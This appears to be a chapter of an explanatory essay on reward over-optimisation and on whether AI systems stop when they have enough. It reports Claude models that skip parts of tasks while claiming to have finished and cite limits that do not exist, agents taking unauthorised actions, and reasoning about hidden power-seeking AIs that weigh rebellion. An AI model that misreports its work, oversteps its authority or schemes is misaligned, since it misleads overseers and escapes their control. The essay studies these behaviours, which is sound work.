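The rise and fall of the true reward suggests a simple remedy, early stopping, in which developers end training before the fall begins. They can prove that a stopping point is safe if they know how wrong the proxy could be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, credit Karwowski and colleagues with a geometric explanation of the fall. In their account, optimisation pushes the agent to a limit on what is possible, and along that limit the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions.

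The earlier content recommendation system, whose proxy counted revenue and engagement but not diversity or well-being, shows how the geometry leads to a stopping rule. The directions in which the proxy and human utility rise fastest are 45 degrees apart. A small change raises a score if it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction in which that score rises fastest. So any small change that points less than 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction also raises human utility, because it is less than 90 degrees away from utility's direction.

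At the start, with revenue and engagement at 1, the system moves in a direction only 8 degrees from the proxy's, because extra revenue takes very little away from diversity. The angle widens as users' attention runs short, and it reaches 45 degrees when all four amounts are at 5, which is exactly where human utility peaks, at 20. To stop there, a designer would need to know only that the proxy was at most 45 degrees off, not which attributes it had left out.

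If the designer thought the proxy might be 60 degrees off, the rule would stop the system at 30 degrees. Utility would be 19.3, so the extra caution would lose little. If the designer wrongly thought the proxy was at most 30 degrees off, the system would continue past the peak to 60 degrees, and the proof would no longer apply. If the proxy could be up to 90 degrees off, no change would be provably safe. The argument also requires utility to be a weighted sum of the attributes, so that its direction stays the same. The rule is therefore most useful for a proxy whose errors people have already measured.

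### Penalising distance from the original model

In practice, developers often add a penalty instead of choosing a moment to stop. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the usual objective for training on human preferences, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. (This β is a weight that the developer chooses, unlike the β in the curves above.) The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

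New probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and one answer scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4. Unlike the agent with a bonus for human behaviour, this policy spreads its choices over many answers.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. It made the gold reward level off sooner, but didn't raise it at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the settings they used. On this evidence, a penalty can keep a model from changing too much, but it doesn't make the changes themselves better.

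The penalty also limits rare events much less tightly than a quantiliser does, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose training raises the probability of one terrible answer from one in a billion to one in a hundred and keeps the relative probabilities of the other answers the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. A quantiliser with the same KL divergence would keep the top 86% of answers and could make the terrible answer at most 1.16 times as likely.

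Whether training would make such a change depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve, and training gives a 1% share to answers that the reward model overrates by at least ten standard deviations. Those answers were so rare before training that the change moves the model 0.48 nats from its starting point, and it raises the average proxy score by about 0.1 standard deviations. Going out to twenty standard deviations doubles the gain but moves the model four times as far in nats. The penalty eventually outweighs the gain, so training doesn't push the model far towards answers with huge errors.

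Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve. For example, the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than x points might be 1/x². The model could then give a probability of one in ten thousand to answers that the proxy overrates by more than 100 million points. This would raise its average score by more than 10,000 points and add less than 0.003 nats of KL divergence. For the penalty to outweigh this gain, β would have to be in the millions. Even then, the model could favour still rarer and larger errors, which would raise the average more and add fewer nats. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the model can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and a small KL divergence while its answers are no better than before.

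A ceiling on the reward prevents this. If rewards can differ by at most 10 points and β is 2, the formula implies no answer becomes more than e^5, or about 148, times as likely. The KL penalty then gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantiliser with a q of 1/148. Satiation is more useful combined with the KL penalty than it was alone, when a capped agent still searched for the last fraction of certainty.

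A commenter under *When to use quantilization* made a similar point about teachers whose pay depends on test results. If pay keeps rising with scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test, but with a pass mark, good teachers who are confident of reaching it can teach properly. The reply was that this doesn't guarantee anything about how much false performance there is to begin with, since every teacher might exploit the test as far as possible. A ceiling on the reward has the same weakness. It limits how much more often bad answers appear, but the reward model can still give a bad answer the maximum reward.

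### Whether developers can find the turning point in advance

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers cannot locate the breaking point before they reach it. They rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which compares how common extreme values are in the true goal and in the proxy's error. If extreme values are more common in the goal, optimising the proxy remains useful. As they become more common in the error relative to the goal, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true goal falls without limit. Developers would need to know the distribution of the error to tell which case applies. But the error is the difference between the proxy and what people really want, and developers use a proxy because they can't write down what people really want.

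Maier and colleagues add that training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the written objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the size of the model.

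The argument is stronger against anyone who claims to know the safe amount of optimisation beforehand than against developers who check as they go. Gao and colleagues could see the gold reward start to fall, and a developer could similarly have people rate samples of answers at intervals and stop when the ratings drop. But sampling would probably miss the rare, enormous errors that matter most here. If one answer in a million is disastrous, a check of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of finding none.

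The mathematical results also cover only particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default but do not prove that it is. Developers also can't use their argument to work out where to set the limit. If they don't know the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, they can't be sure that a given safety margin is wide enough.

Aouad and colleagues offer some guidance on the size of the limit. They ask how the KL budget should depend on the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the improvement over the original model satisfies

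Improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the agent has no information about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget works in much the same way, because K nats are roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers.

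The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. With a smaller budget, developers miss improvements that the data would support, and with a larger one they risk over-optimisation. If there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.01, the data term is 8.7 nats and the improvement is at most 4.2σ. Ten times as much data justifies only another 2.3 nats and raises the limit to 4.7σ.

To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for best-of-n and a second optimisation method, and also when they added noise to the preferences.

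This is better evidence about the effect of data than Gao and colleagues had, since they varied the amount but found no clean rule, but it still concerns average quality. The theory assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, where hardly any answer is more than a few standard deviations worse than the average, so it leaves out the rare disaster that the quantiliser's bound was meant to limit. A developer can use the rule to work out how much optimisation the data can support, but would need a separate estimate of how often the original model does something catastrophic.

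## Whether language models stop when they have enough

The capped clip-maker keeps counting because it can never be completely sure that it has finished. Language models rarely behave like that. When someone asks a model for a summary or a bug fix, it produces one and stops. In February 2026, participants in an online discussion disagreed about how reassuring this is.

The participant who opened the discussion asked how a trained model could acquire an open-ended goal, and suggested three ways. Developers might train the model on tasks with no natural end. They might reward its running total of points without penalising the time it takes. Or training might produce a model that pursues an open-ended objective internally because doing so happened to work well on bounded tasks, though the participant thought this third way very unlikely. The participant rejected a fourth explanation, that doubt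 about whether a task is finished could turn a bounded goal into an open-ended one. The participant argued that current models are satisficers that don't seem to reason about removing the last bit of doubt, and that runaway behaviour like that of the enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water, has not appeared in practice.

Another participant replied that models stop mostly because their capabilities are limited. They lose track of long contexts and learn poorly from what happens during a task. On this view, a more capable model with the same values would start to maximise, so the behaviour of current models is weak evidence about stronger ones. A third participant expected that, however models handle bounded instructions, people would give capable AIs open-ended ones, such as to make the world go really well.

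Both sides accept that models now stop, but disagree about why. A third possibility is that models have learned to save effort, because long outputs take time and money and developers can penalise them in training. Such a model would resemble the capped agent that stopped after three recounts because a fourth wasn't worth the penalty.

### Telling contentment from incapacity

An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose a model has finished a task and has a large unused budget. One tool reports the probability that the work is incomplete, and each check with a second tool cuts that probability by nine-tenths. The experimenter varies how much work each check takes and repeats the test with a stronger model.

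| Why the model stops | Checks take no work | Checks take a lot of work | A stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is content above some probability | Stops at that probability | Stops at that probability | Stops at about the same probability |
| It saves effort | Keeps checking | Stops early | Checks more, if checking has become easier |
| It can't manage a long job | Keeps checking until it loses track | Loses track sooner | Checks for longer |

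Comparing model generations isn't enough to tell a model that saves effort from one that loses track, because both might check more as they improve. The first two columns are more informative, because a model that still stops at 99% when another check takes no work probably treats 99% as enough.

A model might also ignore a tool that reports its uncertainty because it doesn't understand how the tool would help. In a similar case, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that language models searching for good options explored too little, even though they intended to explore and acted on that intention. The options they picked avoided the regions where they were most uncertain, so they learned little, and this looked like a preference for safe choices. Giving them an explicit estimate of the uncertainty only partly solved the problem. So if a model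 ignored the tool, the experimenter would still have to find out whether it was content or just bad at using the tool.

One reason for caution about stronger models is that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks they can complete, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes H steps without error with probability p^H. At 99% accuracy it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. A project to build new instruments for counting paperclips might need thousands of steps, so one generation of models could be incapable of it and the next capable. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models' accuracy varies over long runs and they sometimes correct their mistakes. The absence of such projects so far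 therefore doesn't prove that models stop when they have enough, but the arithmetic doesn't show that a stronger model would start one either.

### A hundred steps with two targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested more directly whether models respect a limit. It ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on several tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model read the current state and its latest reward as text, then replied with how much of each resource to consume or harvest.

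The simplest task had one set point, and random disturbances pushed the level up or down. Both models largely succeeded. When a disturbance pushed the level too high, they took nothing until it fell. This supports the claim that models can detect when they have enough.

A second version had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. Both models sometimes raised one far above its target or neglected the other. In a third task, the model could harvest up to ten units a step and had to divide them between two goals. More was always better, but with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep the totals roughly equal. Both models tended to put everything into one goal.

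The table gives five of the failed runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose published.

| Task | Model | When the failure began | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two set points | GPT-4o mini | On and off from step 8, steadily from step 31 | B is 10,978 above its target |
| Two set points | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | B is 227 above its target |
| Two set points | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | B is 131 above its target |
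| Diminishing returns | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | A has 1,076 units and B has 154 |
| Diminishing returns, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | A has 125 units and B has 1,105 |

In the last run, the model gave every unit to B. If the value of each goal had been the logarithm of its total, by the end another unit of A would have been worth almost nine times as much as another unit of B.

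In a fourth task, the models harvested food from a stock that regrew more slowly when it was small. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up, then harvested two, three and four units in a repeating cycle. The stock returned to its maximum of 20 even after a harvest of four, so the model could have taken at least four every time. A general drive to accumulate doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o mini took too little here when it was greedy on another task.

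Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank models. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an account for the forum LessWrong, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta call the collapse into a single goal frequent when the model had no hint. A hint improved performance notably but didn't prevent every failure. Some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that went wrong usually didn't recover.

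They also explain that they don't average the runs because failures begin at different steps, and because the average would look balanced if the model favoured A in half the runs and B in the other half. This is a good reason not to plot averages, but they could still have counted the failed runs. The count would have been imprecise, since five failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. They published the logs, so others can count the failures.

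Some failures start late, so a short test can make a model look much safer than it is. If each step carried a 1% chance that the model goes wrong for good, about 10% of ten-step runs would fail, compared with about 63% of 100-step runs.

### What kind of runaway it is

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. They do if we look only at the quantities. In the first run in the table, the model increased its dose of B from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, going up five units at a time with a few interruptions.

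But a maximiser would not have done this, because the score fell as B rose above its target. The model could read its falling reward at every step. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for further work, Pihlakas (2025) notes that the rewards became negative and the model ignored them. GPT-4o mini went too far while its score got worse, unlike Bostrom's clip-maker, which does so because it pursues its score relentlessly. The experiments therefore don't confirm the argument about doubt and recounting, but they show that writing a limit into the objective may not be enough if the model stops following the objective.

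Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. A model may continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions, which they call self-imitation drift. It may revert to a habit of maximising learned in training. Its training may have added up different goals linearly, without diminishing returns. Or long repetition may shift its internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

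The regular steps of five fit self-imitation well, since a model that has just typed 15, 20 and 25 may easily type 30 next. Linear scoring explains less. If a unit of either goal is worth the same, giving all ten units to A scores the same as giving five to each, so a linear scorer would have no reason to persist with A. Linear scoring also can't easily explain the failures with two set points, where the quantities were independent, so the model didn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

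Removing the message history would be a good test, because in these tasks the model can work out the right action from the latest state alone. If the failures disappear without the history, the model was probably imitating its earlier moves. If it sees only that B is 200 above its target and still adds more, the cause must be something else. Pihlakas proposes this test, along with reminders of the instructions, a way to return to an earlier point in the run, and a measure of how often and how early different models fail.

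Pihlakas and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench, a longer and more realistic task in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, and models rarely recovered from the worst of them. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's memory filled up. This supports the finding that models can fail after a good start. However, these failures began with mistakes such as forgotten orders and misread delivery schedules, which are much more like incompetence than a drive to accumulate.

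The *BioBlue* tasks are so simple that anyone can see what the right action was, which makes failures easier to diagnose. Their simplicity also limits what we can infer about agents in use. The models had no tools, nothing depended on the outcome, and a few lines of ordinary code could have done the job perfectly. Both models were also much weaker than those developers were using as agents in 2026, so their failure rate, even if we knew it, would be a poor estimate for newer systems.

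### Agents that finish too early

A common complaint about newer models is that they stop before they have finished. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 account from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes this in detail, drawing mainly on one researcher's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently failed to do everything it had been told to do, then claimed to have finished. In one small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report.

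The reports tended to list everything the model had done, sometimes with check marks, and play down what was missing. If an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model might call it future work or cite a time limit that didn't exist. Opus 4.6 had the same problem, but less severely and later in a run. It could handle a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 200,000 for Opus 4.5, and tended to stop early after roughly 500,000 to 700,000.

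That later stopping point is some evidence for the capability explanation. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room, perhaps because running out had been risky during training. But limited capability can't be the whole explanation. When the researcher asked after it stopped whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it hadn't, so it could recognize that work remained, at least when asked.

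Redwood Research suspects that training rewarded skipping difficult parts of tasks. Suppose completing a difficult part takes enough extra text to lower the model's reward by 0.1, while a grader who notices the omission deducts 1. If graders notice 5% of omissions, skipping the part lowers the reward by only 0.05 on average, so the model does better to skip it. If they notice half, skipping lowers the reward by 0.5 on average, and the model does better to finish. A model trained this way would skip mainly the parts that are hard to check, and the researcher found that Opus did.

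So stopping early doesn't show that a model has a modest goal. The researcher calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to look as if it has performed well, and thinks it comes mostly from a jumble of learned habits, not a deliberate plan. A model with this tendency may be a satisficer about the task and still work hard to look successful. In the February dispute, that counts against treating a model's willingness to stop as evidence of contentment.

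This account is limited because the researcher often gives models very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, which makes the problem more common and more visible. Some other users report less of it with OpenAI's Codex. The researcher gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear, but expects similar problems to persist where even experts find the work hard to judge.

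*HarnessBank* (2026), which describes a method for automatically improving an agent's harness (the software that runs a model and gives it tools), found two recurring failures. In the first, the agent gave a final answer too early or without checking it. Requiring a check before the final answer fixed this. In the second, the model kept thinking until it used up its allowance and produced no answer. On five sets of tasks, a single one of these failures accounted for 49% to 88% of what went wrong.

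A capable maximiser would submit an answer before its time ran out, because an empty reply scores nothing, so the endless thinking looks only a little like over-verification. On one set of coding tasks, turning off the model's thinking after the first time it failed to stop helped more than giving it sixteen times as many tokens or turning off thinking from the start. The model evidently needed to think, but it didn't reliably stop at the right point.

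A bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. Redwood Research notes that models sometimes take steps they shouldn't to succeed at difficult tasks, a behaviour Anthropic calls overeagerness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents given bounded evaluation tasks had taken far-reaching unauthorised actions.

### Paying an AI to be content

If a model's main preference is for its work to score well, developers might simply give it a high score. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed that developers find out which unintended preferences an AI has and satisfy those that take few resources, as long as the developers don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Unlike designers who build satiation into an objective by capping it, these developers would be trying to satiate preferences they didn't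 choose.

The comparison is with hunger, which would lead most people to lie or steal if they couldn't eat any other way. That doesn't make them bad people, and feeding them removes the motive. A hungry dog may obey a trainer who is holding food, but it will look for food elsewhere when the trainer can't see it. Developers face the same problem when they want AIs to do safety research that nobody can fully check.

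The procedure starts with a task like those the AI will do in use. Developers choose a neutral outcome, such as the average reward from recent training, for an AI they catch misbehaving, and a satiation fraction, such as 0.99. They then look for an incentive that the AI finds about as good as a 99% chance of the thing it most wants among those they can easily provide, and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. The incentive might be a high reward, money or something else, and the AI must actually receive what it chooses in these experiments. After repeating this for various tasks, developers know roughly what to offer for each kind. In use, they give the AI that incentive whenever it appears to have cooperated, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

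Giving an AI a high reward can cost very little. If its objective is satisfied when developers calculate a training update from a perfect score, whether or not they use the updated model, they can do the calculation and discard the result. Doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model, which might be acceptable for important work.

Payment should reduce an AI's motive for subversion. Suppose the thing the AI wants most is worth 1 to it and the neutral outcome is worth 0. On this scale, the payment is worth 0.99. If the AI is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise, cooperation is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Rebellion is worth its probability of success, so the AI rebels only if it thinks that probability is above 89.1%. If honest work without the payment were worth only 0.3 to it, a probability above 30% would be enough.

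The risk-averse AIs that Forethought proposes would also cooperate for a modest payment, but developers would have to train them to value large gains very little. Satiation needs no such training if the AI's unintended preferences already take little to satisfy. It could also avoid a familiar problem with punishment. When developers catch an AI cheating and train against it, they may only teach it to cheat where they can't see. An AI whose preferences are satisfied has less reason to cheat and more reason to admit what it wants.

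Redwood Research says that finding out what an AI wants is probably the biggest current obstacle. The AI may not believe the offer, or may deny a preference that it expects developers to disapprove of. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences, though in one it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task. Two trials are far too few to tell whether what it said about its preferences was accurate.

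Developers might avoid the guesswork by deliberately training in a preference that is easy to satisfy. One suggestion is an AI that values the time a tungsten cube spends on a certain desk, discounted so that half of all the possible value comes in the first three years. Developers could easily keep the cube there. But the AI could still doubt that it would stay, and if it cared enough, that doubt would give it a reason to guard the cube, keep checking that it was still there, and prevent anyone from moving it.

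One weakness of the plan, which Redwood Research acknowledges, is that the AI may have ambitious goals that it doesn't reveal. Suppose 90% of its motivation is a wish for reward and 10% is a wish for long-term power. Once it has its reward, little competes with the wish for power, so the AI may behave almost as if it wanted nothing else, though it would still avoid getting caught. Rewarding such an AI could make things worse. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to establish than that some of them are.

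Satisfying the AI's wish for a high score may also make it try less hard. Without that wish, it might give up when its code repeatedly fails the tests, and the agents described above already stop too early. Redwood Research thinks a little more training could restore the effort, but the training might also make the AI harder to satisfy. On the other hand, if the AI cuts corners because it wants to look successful, satisfying that desire could leave more room for a genuine wish to help. Developers could compare satisfied and unsatisfied agents on tasks they can check. The comparison would be less reliable for research that nobody can easily judge, which is the work Redwood Research most hopes to improve.

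As with the risk-averse AIs, the bargain fails if the AI is confident enough of winning. A weak AI might rebel by mistake because it overestimates its chances, and an AI vastly more powerful than people could correctly put its chances above 99%. Redwood Research accepts that satiation offers no lasting protection against such an AI, and recommends it mainly for earlier AIs that can't yet take control but could help make later ones safe.
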